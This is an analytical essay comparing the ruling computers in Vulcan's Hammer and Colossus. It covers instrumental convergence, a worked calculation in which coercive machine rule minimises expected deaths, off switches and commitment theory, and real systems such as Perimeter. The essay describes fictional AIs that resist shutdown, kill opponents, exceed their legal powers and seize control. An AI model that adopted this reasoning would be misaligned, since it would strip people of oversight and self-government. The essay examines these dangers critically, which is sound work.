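The hammers in *Vulcan's Hammer* are flying weapons, not androids. Dill mistakes the one in the corridor for a flying animal, Barris compares them to wasps, and in the final battle they come in an immense swarm, moving so fast that they vanish and reappear as "slender needles". Summaries of the novel differ on what they are. The blurb on Dick's official website calls them "hammer-headed robots", and other accounts call them killer androids. The Arrow cover's "winged terror" and Fantasy Literature's "flying superweapons" are closer to the novel's description.

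Vulcan 3 first used the hammers to replace the reports that Dill was holding back, and only later rewired them as weapons, which suggests that it did not set out to fight people. It stopped depending on people first for information and then for force. Colossus followed the opposite order, since it had the missiles from the start and later made Forbin's staff install the cameras.

Armed hammers then try to kill Father Fields. They also murder the schoolteacher Agnes Parker and destroy Vulcan 2. Barris concludes that Vulcan 3 must have identified all its enemies. He is probably right, since its targets include both the founder of the Healers and the computer that was advising Dill.

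### Vulcan 2 against Vulcan 3

Besides recommending secrecy, Vulcan 2 had helped found the Healers to bring down its successor, so the popular revolt against government by computer is partly a computer's project. The crowd in Alabama suggests that the anger behind the revolt is real. The Healers believe they are fighting for human self-government, but they are also fighting for one machine against another. The World Dick Made sums up the plot as two supercomputers trying to destroy each other, with people caught in the middle.

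The novel gives Vulcan 2 several motives for hiding the Healers from Vulcan 3. It had deduced, "on a theoretical level", that Vulcan 3 would develop something close to the survival drive of a living thing. It feared a massacre if Vulcan 3 learned of the movement. It also feared that Vulcan 3 would soon replace it altogether. This last fear makes Vulcan 2 an unreliable witness, because it had a reason to describe its replacement as dangerous. Secrecy also served Vulcan 2's own plan, since the movement needed time to grow before Vulcan 3 noticed it.

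Vulcan 2 helped to create the danger it warned about, although its warning seems to be proved right when Vulcan 3 later kills people. By the time Dill, Vulcan 3's chief official, hears the rustling in the corridor, he is deceiving the computer and a movement is trying to destroy it, and Vulcan 2 is behind both. Even if Vulcan 3 wanted only to do its legal job, it would have reason to look for the missing data and to treat the people hiding it as a threat. The novel never shows how Vulcan 3 would have behaved if Dill had told it the truth.

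Dick tells most of the story through Barris and Dill and doesn't show the computer's thoughts, which makes Vulcan 3 harder to judge. Readers learn its aims mainly from its enemies. The fullest assessment comes from the wreck of Vulcan 2, which Barris salvages after the attack. The recovered material includes Vulcan 2's judgement that its successor is "in essence alive".

### Treason in Geneva

Barris and Dill waste much of the book suspecting each other. Barris thinks, correctly, that Dill may be cutting the directors off from the computer. Dill receives a letter accusing Barris of contacts with the Healers and searches Barris's file, which describes a routine life of "virtue and work". After Vulcan 2 is destroyed, they compare what they know, agree to fight together, and go to Geneva for an emergency meeting of the directors.

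At the meeting, Dill faces an indictment for treason because he withheld data from Vulcan 3. The charge is accurate, since the law gave Vulcan 3 the power to decide policy and he had deprived it of the facts it needed. The directors who side with the computer can say they are upholding the constitution, and Barris, the hero, is a rebel against the lawful government. Vulcan 3 can rely on some of its officials to obey because obeying it is their duty, whereas the machine in *Colossus* has to threaten officials who know it has no right to command them.

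The meeting turns into a fight, in which Dill dies, and the directors split into two factions. Barris escapes to New York and allies with Fields. They plan a raid on the underground fortress that houses Vulcan 3, using three fast military cruisers and a hundred picked men. Its success depends on the first ten minutes inside. The hammers attack in a swarm, but the raiders fight their way to the lowest level and destroy the computer with a bomb.

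*Vulcan's Hammer* ends far more hopefully than *Colossus*, partly because the two machines protect themselves differently. Colossus responds to sabotage by threatening cities and setting off warheads, so any attempt to stop it may kill thousands of people elsewhere. Vulcan 3 depends on the hammers and on the directors' loyalty. Once some directors change sides, they can send ships and soldiers against a single target whose location they know. Dick gives no reason to think that a ruling computer would always be so exposed.

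### From magazine story to novel

Dick wrote the first version early in his career. His agents, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, received the manuscript on 16 April, but scholars disagree about whether the year was 1953 or 1954. Frank Hollander argued for 1953 in a letter to the fanzine Simulacrum Meltdown (2001). Hollander's list shows that the agency received 34 other stories from Dick in 1953, including two more long ones, "Time Pawn" in June and "A Glass of Darkness" in August. By March 1954, Dick had finished the novel *Solar Lottery* and was working mostly on novels. Hollander thought that a long story "that never came together" fitted better in the earlier period.

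This evidence is circumstantial but reasonable. Both dates put the story before the summer of 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as a field of research. Dick therefore had no research programme in thinking machines to draw on when he wrote about computers that advised governments.

*Future Science Fiction* published the story in 1956, at about 22,800 words. In January 1960, Dick's agency forwarded a letter from Donald Wollheim, the editor at Ace Books, who wanted him to expand it into a 40,000-word novel. Dick was reluctant. He regarded his realistic novels as his real work, and he had written about nine of them, none yet published. He had also just expanded "Time Pawn" for Wollheim, which he said had almost killed him, and Wollheim had disliked the result. Now Ace was asking for months of work without promising to buy it. But his wife was expecting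 his first child, and he earned his living from science fiction.

Dick replied to his agent on 4 January 1960, after three days of rereading the story and making notes. He called the magazine version "a botched job", said he had botched it himself, and ranked it among his worst efforts. But he thought parts of it were "good, even superb", with the best ideas in roughly the first third. He called the ending "terrible". He expected the novel to turn out "really swell" if he could get a firmer commitment from Ace.

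He wrote the novel in March and April, and Ace published it that September at 35 cents, bound back to back with John Brunner's *The Skynappers*. A website about Dick's books lists the short version and the novel as distinct works, though the plot is largely the same. Hollander gives their lengths as 60 and 135 paperback pages, which overstates the expansion. If Dick kept to Wollheim's target, the word count did not quite double.

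The letter is the best guide to what he meant to change. He proposed to build up the strongest parts and cut or reduce the weaker ones, but not to add new ideas as he had for "Time Pawn". If he followed this plan, most of the added material should be in the early chapters, with the directors, the schoolroom and the request forms. These chapters also explain how Unity works and how Dill can deceive everybody in it.

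### Reception

Critics have mostly ranked the novel near the bottom of Dick's work. The Scottish critic David Pringle called it "very minor". Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin named it and *Dr. Futurity*, the expanded "Time Pawn", as Dick's two worst science fiction novels. He described the storming of the fortress as "a scene that defines anticlimax", so the expansion apparently did not fix the fault that had bothered Dick most. The World Dick Made calls the book a "by-the-numbers potboiler".

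The review in Fantasy Literature, which quotes Pringle and Sutin, is more favourable. The reviewer found the book gripping and liked that anyone in Unity might secretly be a Healer, or the reverse, but thought that the battle was rushed, that the descriptions of Vulcan 3 and its bunker were vague and that the book had no humour, which is unusual for Dick. In November 2021, film companies announced an adaptation directed by Francis Lawrence.

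Recent academic critics have taken the novel more seriously, as a study of surveillance. They compare the hammers to the unseen inspector in the panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could watch every cell. The comparison suits Unity's hidden cameras and anxious schoolteachers better than it suits the hammers. Bentham's prisoners behave well because they know that somebody may be watching. Almost nobody in the novel knows that the hammers exist, so for most of the story they cannot frighten anyone into obedience. Vulcan 3 is also not all-seeing for most of its reign, and it builds the hammers because its own government has hidden a mass movement from it.

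## Two readings: too much obedience or a will of its own

Vulcan 3 may build the hammers to do its legal job, to protect itself, or both, and readers disagree in a similar way about Colossus. On the *obedience reading*, a machine takes over because ruling is the best way to carry out its mandate. On the *ambition reading*, it stops serving the mandate and begins to want things for itself. Better instructions might have saved people from an overly obedient machine, but they would not help against one that no longer cared about its instructions.

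### Obeying too well

The simplest evidence for obedience is Colossus's broadcast near the end of the film, in which it tells the world that its builders made it to prevent war and that it has now done so. Strange Horizons also explains the takeover as a result of that purpose: people start wars, so a machine that must secure world peace has to control people, and absolute power becomes part of its objective. In *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, Noessel argues that nearly everything the computer does follows once a viewer accepts a general artificial intelligence with the goal of preventing war. The one thing he can't believe is that its builders would make it impossible to unplug. In Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card*, he concludes that Colossus "does exactly what it was programmed to do".

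This kind of obedience, called *literal goal pursuit*, follows the wording of an instruction but ignores what the people who gave it meant or also cared about. People who ask for an end to war also want to stay alive, keep their homes and choose their own governments. They rarely say so, because a human general would take it for granted. In Noessel's reading, Colossus optimises for preventing war and ignores how people want to be treated.

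Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described the danger six years before Jones's novel appeared. He cited the checkers programs of the day as evidence against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, from which many concluded that machines must always remain under human control. Such a program chose its moves by assigning numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of earlier games and worked out which weights would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

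Wiener expected that learning machines might one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Humanity would probably be dead before the machines had enough real nuclear wars to learn from, so they would have to practise on war games, as officers do. A checkers player wants only to win under the rules, but in a war game somebody has to decide what counts as winning. If that definition differs from what the country really wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival.

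Wiener compared such machines to the literal-minded magic in folk tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum from a factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Harm occurs in these cases because the purpose is wrong or incomplete and nobody can step in soon enough. Wiener warned that where people cannot interfere once a machine has started, its goal has to be "the purpose which we really desire" and not something that merely resembles it. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks on how closely such passages match the forum's discussions of AI risk.

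The people who build Colossus make both mistakes by giving it a short mandate and then shutting themselves out of the mountain. "The Monkey's Paw" is a closer parallel than the war game, because the war-game machine pursues a poor substitute for what people want. People did want an end to war, just as the father wanted £200, but neither said what they would refuse to sacrifice for it.

### Why a peacekeeper would seek power

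Wiener's examples, such as the bottle factory, show how an obedient machine can do harm, but they don't explain why a machine would try to take over. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered a reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took care to counteract these tendencies, because it can't win games while switched off and could win more with more computing power.

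The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different goals give a capable agent the same reasons to survive, gain resources and resist interference. These aims are instrumental because the agent pursues them as means to something else, so it need not fear death or enjoy power.

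A machine with a mandate to prevent war could therefore conclude that it should keep itself running, because it can't prevent wars once dismantled. It could also conclude that it should keep people from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would stop preventing wars. Better information and faster reasoning would help it see wars coming sooner, and missiles and obedient governments would let it act on what it saw. None of these steps requires a desire that didn't come from the mandate.

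Bostrom listed five subgoals of this kind. Most of them have a counterpart in the two stories:

| Subgoal | Colossus, later the merged machine | Vulcan 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | Has the people who tried to overload it executed | Destroys Vulcan 2 and tries to kill Father Fields |
| Keep its present goal | No clear example | No clear example |
| Think better and know more | Links itself to Guardian and has cameras installed | Infers that somebody is hiding a movement, then sends out hammers to collect data |
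| Improve its technology | Designs its own voice and a larger computer | Designs the hammers and rewires them as weapons |
| Gain resources | Has both arsenals aimed at the rest of the world | Builds a swarm of hammers |

The second row is empty because nobody in either story tries to give the computer a new goal. Its opponents hide data from it, disarm its missiles or blow it up. Noessel makes a similar comparison for the film and adds that the computer uses murder to improve its control of people.

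The thesis applies only to machines that plan ahead to bring about some state of the world. A device that fires missiles when its sensors detect an attack, and otherwise does nothing, would not defend itself or design a successor. The President describes such a device when he promises that Colossus cannot act without a threat. If the obedience reading is right, he must be mistaken, and Forbin's team must have given Colossus an outcome to achieve rather than a rule to follow, perhaps without noticing the difference. The film never shows the instructions.

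### A worked example

With some invented figures, it is easy to see how a mandate could lead to coercion without any malice. Suppose that a computer is planning for the next 50 years and that each nuclear war would kill 500 million people. It can choose between three arrangements:

- It advises governments, which make the decisions, as the Vulcan computers did before 1993. The risk of war is 1% a year.
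- It runs the defences itself, but people can veto its decisions. The risk is 0.5% a year.
- It rules by force, after killing 10,000 people to establish its authority. The risk is 0.01% a year.

To find the expected deaths, the computer multiplies the yearly risk by 50 years and by 500 million, then adds anyone it kills at the start.

| Arrangement | Expected wars in 50 years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
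| Advice | 0.5 | 250 million |
| Human veto | 0.25 | 125 million |
| Coercive rule | 0.005 | 2.51 million |

This method allows for more than one war in the period. If there could be only one, the totals would be roughly 198 million, 111 million and 2.5 million, and the order would be the same.

If the objective counts only deaths, the computer chooses coercion. The 10,000 killings barely affect the result, and it would make the same choice even if it had to kill 100 million people at the start. Noessel makes a rougher calculation for the film. He estimates that wars have killed between 150 million and 1 billion people in all of history, and reckons that "a thing that thinks in numbers" would find it well worth sacrificing a million people to save a billion.

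The calculation leaves out the loss of self-government. Coercion leads to about 122.5 million fewer expected deaths than the human veto, so the veto is the better choice only if losing self-government is worse than that many deaths. People might equate that loss with far more deaths or far fewer, but the computer cannot work out the number from an instruction to prevent war, so somebody has to supply it.

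The computer's choice depends as much on its estimates as on its values. If resistance to its rule raised the risk of war back to 0.5% a year, coercion would have no advantage over the veto. A computer that has never governed anyone can only guess how much resistance would raise that risk.

It is also unclear what counts as a war. Sci-fi Interfaces regrets that Forbin never asks Colossus whether it is itself at war with humanity, and so acting against its own programming. If the objective is to minimise deaths, calling the strikes a war changes nothing, because the 10,000 victims are already in the total. If the objective is to minimise the number of wars, coercion is easily the best arrangement as long as the computer's own attacks don't count, with 0.005 expected wars. Counting the opening attack adds one certain war, which raises the total to 1.005 and makes coercion the worst of the three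 arrangements.

Coercion does better than the human veto after about 204 years, because the opening attack happens once while the veto adds an average of one war every 200 years. This holds only if the computer never has to attack again. A flat ban on making war would rule out coercion however far ahead the computer planned.

In the film, the merged machine announces that it will not permit war, and during the same broadcast it sets off two nuclear warheads to punish two governments. It evidently doesn't regard its own attacks as war. A person drafting a defence mandate in the 1960s would have thought of war as conflict between states, and could easily have overlooked the computer as a possible aggressor.

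### The case for a will of its own

Critics who describe Colossus briefly tend to call it ambitious. In SF Encyclopedia it "develops ambitions of its own, ignoring all commands", and in TCM's synopsis it is "assuming a personality of its own" when it threatens to retaliate for the broken link. Kirkus Reviews described the novel's machines as "capable of free thought", and Frame Rated writes of a "megalomaniac computer". None of them argues for this reading, but the film gives viewers good reason for it. Colossus scolds Forbin like a parent ("You are being irrational. Go back to bed"), and Noessel notes that it even makes a joke.

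Colossus's speech is stronger evidence of a will of its own than its manner is. As RetroZap quotes the speech, Colossus will not permit war because war is "wasteful and pointless". A machine that was only following orders would need no opinion about war, although it might offer one to persuade its audience. Colossus also plans to extend itself into more machines "devoted to the wider fields of truth and knowledge". Nobody in the film has asked it to do research for its own sake, and keeping the peace doesn't obviously require such research.

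Wiener can also be cited for this reading. In the same essay, he compared the intelligent machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both clever and completely obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a Greek philosopher who is enslaved by a less intelligent Roman and ends up controlling his master. Wiener thought that more capable machines would bring closer the dominance over humanity that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted.

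One weakness of the comparison is that the Greek had wishes of his own before anybody enslaved him, while a computer has to get its wishes from somewhere. In Wiener's account of machine learning, the checkers program revised its own strategy, which suggests how a computer might escape its programmer's control. But that program changed only its methods, and its goal was still to win at checkers.

The ambition reading has stronger support in *Vulcan's Hammer*, because a character in the novel proposes it. Vulcan 2 predicts that its successor will develop a survival drive, and it goes further in its salvaged report. There it says that Vulcan 3 has "cognitive faculties operating on a value level" and handles "nonrational values of an ultimate kind", then calls it "in essence alive".

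The survival drive is weak evidence that Vulcan 3 has a will of its own. Instrumental convergence would lead even an entirely obedient computer to protect itself, because it can't make policy once it has been destroyed. The remark about ultimate values is much better evidence. An ultimate value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and "nonrational" implies that Vulcan 3 did not derive it from the mandate. If the report is right, Vulcan 3 has acquired new goals. The nations gave it power in 1993 because it had no interests to favour, so they would no longer have that reason to trust it.

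Calling the machine "alive" adds little to this. It could serve its mandate faithfully or pursue power relentlessly whether or not it was conscious, and the goals it acted on would affect the people under its rule either way.

The report comes from a rival that was already plotting against Vulcan 3. Barris accepts it, but even he describes something that sounds more like indifference than ambition. He says that to Vulcan 3 "we are objects, not people", and that the hammers kill people only when they get in the way. He compares the hammers to wasps, which attack without wanting to and without orders, and says "they do it because we are there". A machine pursuing its mandate literally would look much the same to the people in its way.

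### Which acts the mandate explains

An obedient machine and an ambitious one would both protect themselves and gather power, so most of what Colossus and Vulcan 3 do fits either reading. Better evidence would be acts that increase the machine's power without serving its mandate, which suggest ambition, or acts that serve the mandate but reduce its power, which suggest obedience.

In TCM's synopsis, Colossus acquires a personality when it demands the link back. But a mandate to prevent war explains this demand better than it explains almost anything else in the film. The most dangerous war would have been between the superpowers, and two computers in constant contact, each controlling one side's missiles, could make sure it never happened. Without the link, each would have to guess what the other was about to do.

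The mandate the President announces, to defend the free world, does not explain the demand well. Colossus shares its discoveries with the enemy's computer, then joins it in an ultimatum. While a Soviet missile flies towards Texas, Colossus waits until the Americans have given in before shooting it down, whereas a loyal defender would have done so at once. The obedience reading therefore depends on the machine's own later wording, "prevent war".

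The merger may explain the change of wording, although nobody in the film suggests this. Colossus had orders to defend America against the Soviet Union, and Guardian presumably had the opposite orders. One machine cannot fully carry out both, but it can protect both countries by preventing a war between them. If so, the merged machine kept what the two sets of orders had in common. It would still be obeying its builders in part, though neither government would have chosen the result.

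A mandate to prevent war can also explain most of the killings. Kuprin knew how Guardian worked and might have helped to disable it, and the executions discourage sabotage. The deaths in the Siberian town are harder to explain. As Noessel points out, the machine killed people whose government was already trying to comply, which helps to keep the peace only if the machine had to show that it would enforce its deadlines.

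The invented figures from the worked example could justify even the destruction of Los Angeles in the novel, which looks like pure revenge because the sabotage has already failed. Suppose the city has three million people and the world returns to the human veto if the machine loses control. Destroying the city would then reduce expected deaths as long as it cut the chance of losing control by about 2.5 percentage points. This is a reason to be suspicious of the obedience reading, since almost any atrocity can be presented as a service to peace with the right estimates, and Jones's machine never has to show anybody its estimates.

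Famine is harder to explain as obedience. The machine never says that it will end famine in order to prevent war. It lists famine, overpopulation and disease as problems that people have been unable to solve. One could argue that hungry countries go to war and that well-fed people are less likely to rebel, and the machine does predict that self-interest will make people defend it. But it may have picked up the idea of ending famine from the President's address at the activation. In that case, it has noticed what its builders wanted beyond their instructions, and it is less literal-minded than the obedience reading implies.

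The mandate can explain the move to Crete only if the machine treats peace as something to maximise. The merged machine says that it has achieved its object, then orders a larger computer. If its task were to make war reasonably unlikely, it would already have enough power and could stop, but the task of making war as unlikely as possible would never be finished. In the worked example, lowering the yearly risk from 0.01% to 0.001% would prevent another 2.25 million expected deaths, and an objective that counts only deaths would give no weight to moving half a million islanders. But the machine's own explanation for building more machines is about truth and knowledge, which fits the ambition reading better.

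Jones's sequels support both readings. EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* ends with Colossus as humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to guard themselves. A machine that wanted power for its own sake would not plan for a time when people no longer needed it, though Colossus might well be the one to decide when that time had come. But its experiments on human emotion in the second book have no clear connection with preventing war. They might help it predict rebellion, but testing whether a man will die for a painting seems a needlessly elaborate way to do that.

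The two readings are harder to tell apart in Vulcan 3's case, because little falls outside a mandate that covers all high-level policy. Even an obedient computer would have had reason to look for the missing data and to treat Fields and Vulcan 2 as enemies of the lawful order. The murder of Agnes Parker makes less sense. She was a frightened schoolteacher who taught the approved history, and her worst offence was failing to keep a nine-year-old quiet, so it is difficult to see how killing her served either peace or a machine's ambition.

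The film of *Colossus* therefore supports the obedience reading for most of its length, provided that the machine has described its mandate correctly. That reading starts to become less convincing at the broadcast. The ambition reading is more plausible in the novel, where Colossus asks for the link although Forbin built it without the ability to ask for anything, but an unexpected ability is different from a new goal. In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Dick seems to intend the ambition reading, because Vulcan 2 states it, Barris believes it, and no other character offers another explanation. The events would also fit an obedient computer that its own government had lied to.

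### Whether "literal" is the right word

Colossus would have been much less dangerous if it had taken the President's description of it literally, because it would have stayed inside its mountain and waited for an attack. Instead, it infers the purpose behind the words, extends that purpose to the whole planet and adopts whatever means will achieve it. Lawyers call this purposive rather than literal interpretation.

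Unlike the magic in Wiener's folk tales, Colossus goes on to reorganise the world. The monkey's paw stops after delivering £200 because that is what the man asked for.

Colossus takes its instructions literally only when it comes to limits. Nobody told it not to rule people, kill them or take their island, so it treats all three as permitted. Vulcan 3 does something similar with a law that gave it absolute power to determine policy. Read strictly, the law let Vulcan 3 decide what should happen and left Unity's officials to carry it out. The law did not allow it a private army, but it builds one anyway.

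Both machines partly fit the definition of literal goal pursuit, since they disregard other things their makers cared about. But "single-minded" would describe them better than "literal", because they interpret their powers broadly and their limits narrowly, as an ambitious official might.

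## The view that the fault lies with those who gave up control

Colossus can threaten the world only because a President gave it control of missiles and kept no way to take that control back. On a political reading of both stories, the handover of power is the decisive event and matters much more than whether the machine later obeys too well or wants power for itself. People who give up every means of correcting a ruler depend on its good behaviour, and they are to blame for that dependence.

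One way to test this reading is to put a general inside the mountain in place of Colossus. If he had sole control of the missiles and nobody could reach or replace him, he could issue much the same ultimatum, and the President would have no better answer to it. A completely loyal machine would be safer, but a false alarm like the one at NORAD in 1979 could still lead it to start a war, and its builders would be unable to intervene.

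The machine's character also matters. A general could not have found Guardian within minutes or worked out a common language with it, and a machine that behaved as the President described would never have demanded a link. The handover made the takeover possible but not certain, so the political reading works better as an account of who is to blame than as a full explanation of what happens. The President and Forbin gave up control without knowing what Colossus would do, and they knew they couldn't stop it if they were wrong.

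In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards set such decisions in a wider culture. He used "closed world" to mean a setting where everything bears on one central struggle and there is nowhere outside it to go. He argued that Cold War politics and computers together encouraged Americans to see the whole planet this way, as a single space they could watch and control from a centre. The term comes from the study of drama, where critics contrast closed worlds with "green worlds" such as the forests of Shakespeare's comedies, in which characters escape the rules of the city. The film of *Colossus* has almost no green world. Forbin's trip to Rome, out of the machine's hearing, ends with Kuprin's death. Once the cameras are in place, Forbin has privacy only in his bedroom, on the nights the machine allows.

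Edwards was explaining a way of thinking rather than assigning blame, but his history supports the political reading. If officials see nuclear war as a problem of information and speed, a faster machine with more information looks like the answer, and who can overrule it seems secondary. On this reading, Colossus takes over a system of central control that people had already built.

A computer's conclusions can depend heavily on the people around it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a real Soviet program that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert during a NATO exercise. VRYAN had no authority and no goals of its own. Like Jason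 Dill in *Vulcan's Hammer*, the officials controlled what information the computer received, although they seem to have misled themselves as well.

### A secret order and a public law

In *Colossus*, a few officials decide in secret to hand over control, and the public hears about it too late to object. The President also decides for the rest of the "free world", whose people never voted for him. The Soviet government doesn't announce Guardian until Colossus exposes it.

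*Vulcan's Hammer* gives no support to the idea that an open debate would have prevented the disaster. The laws of 1993 were public, dozens of nations agreed to them, and children learn about them at school. By most standards this is a far more legitimate way to hand over power, but it still produces a computer with a wider mandate than Colossus's and a government that treats its opponents as mentally ill.

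Consent also weakens with time. The nations that agreed to the laws had just survived an atomic war and had good reason to distrust human leaders. Marion Fields, the nine-year-old who questions Dill in class, was born about 27 years later and never agreed to them. Her situation is close to *lock-in*, in which people can no longer change the rules or values they live under. The characters who want to change the arrangement turn to mob violence, secrecy and finally a bomb.

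Blame also falls differently in the two novels. In *Colossus*, most of it falls on a handful of people for what they did before the activation, because afterwards they act under threat. Vulcan 3's officials have a choice for much longer. For 36 years they carry its questions and enforce its decisions, mostly because they think the law requires it. When some of the directors change sides, the computer soon falls. Every official who kept the system running was therefore renewing the handover, which is why the political reading fits Dick's novel particularly well.

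### The objection that nobody would leave out the off switch

In *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, Noessel accepts most of the film's premises, but not that scientists and engineers would make the machine impossible to unplug. "Who thought this was a good idea?" he asks. He concedes that it is hard to decide who may pull the plug and when. He also mentions the case against having an off switch, which is that human judgement produced the Cold War and a machine under human control could not get people out of it. He still wants a panic button until people are better at making AI.

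If he is right, the political reading is much weaker, because the characters would be at fault for a blunder that no real government would make. The best reply comes from the theory of commitment, which explains why a government might remove the switch on purpose.

The American strategist Thomas Schelling explained the idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the game of chicken, in which two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. Each driver would rather swerve than die, so neither can easily convince the other that he won't swerve. But if one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window and the other sees him do it, the other has to give way, because the first has given up his ability to swerve.

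The same reasoning applies to nuclear retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enemy would gain 10 units of whatever it values by attacking and lose 100 to retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if the enemy thinks the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If it believes that a president with an off switch would stop the retaliation 95 times out of 100, the chance is 5% and the threat won't deter it. Removing the switch would raise the chance to nearly 100%, so a president who wanted to keep the peace might have it removed.

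In *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character makes this argument for the Soviet doomsday machine, saying it is credible because of its "automated and irrevocable decision making process which rules out human meddling". The film also shows that the argument fails if the other side doesn't know about the machine. The Soviet leaders have switched it on but have not yet announced it, so it doesn't deter the American general who sends his bombers to attack.

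Guardian has the same fault. While it is secret, it deters the Americans no more than ordinary missiles would, but a mistake by it would be just as dangerous as one by an announced machine. Colossus is a better deterrent because the President announces it on the first day. However, each government gave up control without knowing that the other was doing the same, like two drivers in Schelling's game of chicken who both throw away their steering wheels and die in the crash.

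### How much the commitment argument justifies

A threat can work even if it might not be carried out. Schelling described two climbers roped together, one of whom wants to coerce the other. He can't credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too, but he can move closer to the edge and make an accident more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In the example above, any chance of retaliation over 10% is enough to deter the enemy. If a president would use the off switch 80 times out of 100, the remaining 20% chance of retaliation deters the enemy about as well as certainty, and the president keeps the switch.

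Removing the off switch also creates a risk, because people could use it to prevent some mistaken launches. If a fully automatic system had a 0.5% chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years would be about 22%. In the best-known similar case, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning on.

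A government might also try to get both benefits by announcing that it has no switch and secretly keeping one. This would deter the enemy only while it believed the announcement, and each side in the Cold War had spies looking for this kind of secret. The more people who knew how to use the switch, the more likely the secret would be to leak. Keeping a secret switch would still have been a reasonable risk for Colossus's builders, and the film doesn't explain why they didn't take it.

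The more serious problem is that the commitment argument supports a much simpler machine than Colossus. A car without a steering wheel goes straight on, which is all its driver needs. A doomsday machine needs sensors and a rule for when to fire, and the less it can do beyond that, the easier it is to predict. Forbin's team built a machine that could study the world, reason about it and form its own plans, and then gave up control of it. In Schelling's game, this would be like handing the wheel to a stranger. The argument gives a government a reason to make retaliation irrevocable, but no reason to make an open-ended intelligence irrevocable as well.

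For Vulcan 3, the commitment is a promise between nations instead of a threat against an enemy. Each government gives up its freedom to make war because the others do too. This explains why no single nation should have a veto, but not why all of them together should lack one. People still propose having AI systems enforce treaties, and such a system could let the member nations end the arrangement by a large majority.

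### Perimeter, the nearest real case

The Soviet Union did automate part of its nuclear retaliation, with a system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once officers had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the Soviet leaders. If the link was down, the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

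Perimeter therefore left the last decision to a person, though an unelected one whom the leaders could no longer instruct. The Americans delegated in a similar way. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized military commanders to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances, partly so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the president.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, and the West learned about it only after the Cold War, so it can't have worked as a public threat. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that it was meant to restrain the Soviet side. Leaders who knew retaliation would follow even if they died would feel less pressure to launch at once on a doubtful warning. If so, Perimeter's automation gave leaders more time to decide, whereas Colossus takes the decision away from them.

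Perimeter is mixed evidence on Noessel's objection. A superpower was willing to automate most of the steps towards a nuclear launch, but it left the last step to a person and did not leave the system permanently in charge. In 2019 the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further, arguing that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" because newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, leave too little time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz, who quote them, note that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use.

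### Testing whether automated threats are more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument on people who might be the targets of an automated threat. They ran three survey experiments in Britain, registering their predictions in advance. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warns NATO vaguely not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, then threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if it does. In some versions he keeps control of the decision to launch. In others he announces that an AI system will launch automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is switched on.

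An explicit nuclear threat worked better than the vague warning, with or without automation. In the first experiment, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% to 56%, while support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. The evidence that automation added anything was less consistent:

| Automated threat compared with one under Putin's control | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
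|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

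The second experiment is the most relevant to the off switch. In the first, participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the second because a real system might well include some kind of override. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer made people significantly less willing to defy it. This could mean that a threat deters people less when they can imagine somebody cancelling it. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiments used different people and the politicians, who also read the version without the sentence, did become less willing to defy the automated threat.

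Oddly, the politicians were more inclined to back down from a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer as they could with Putin. Or the politicians may have thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. With only 117 participants, the result may also be partly chance.

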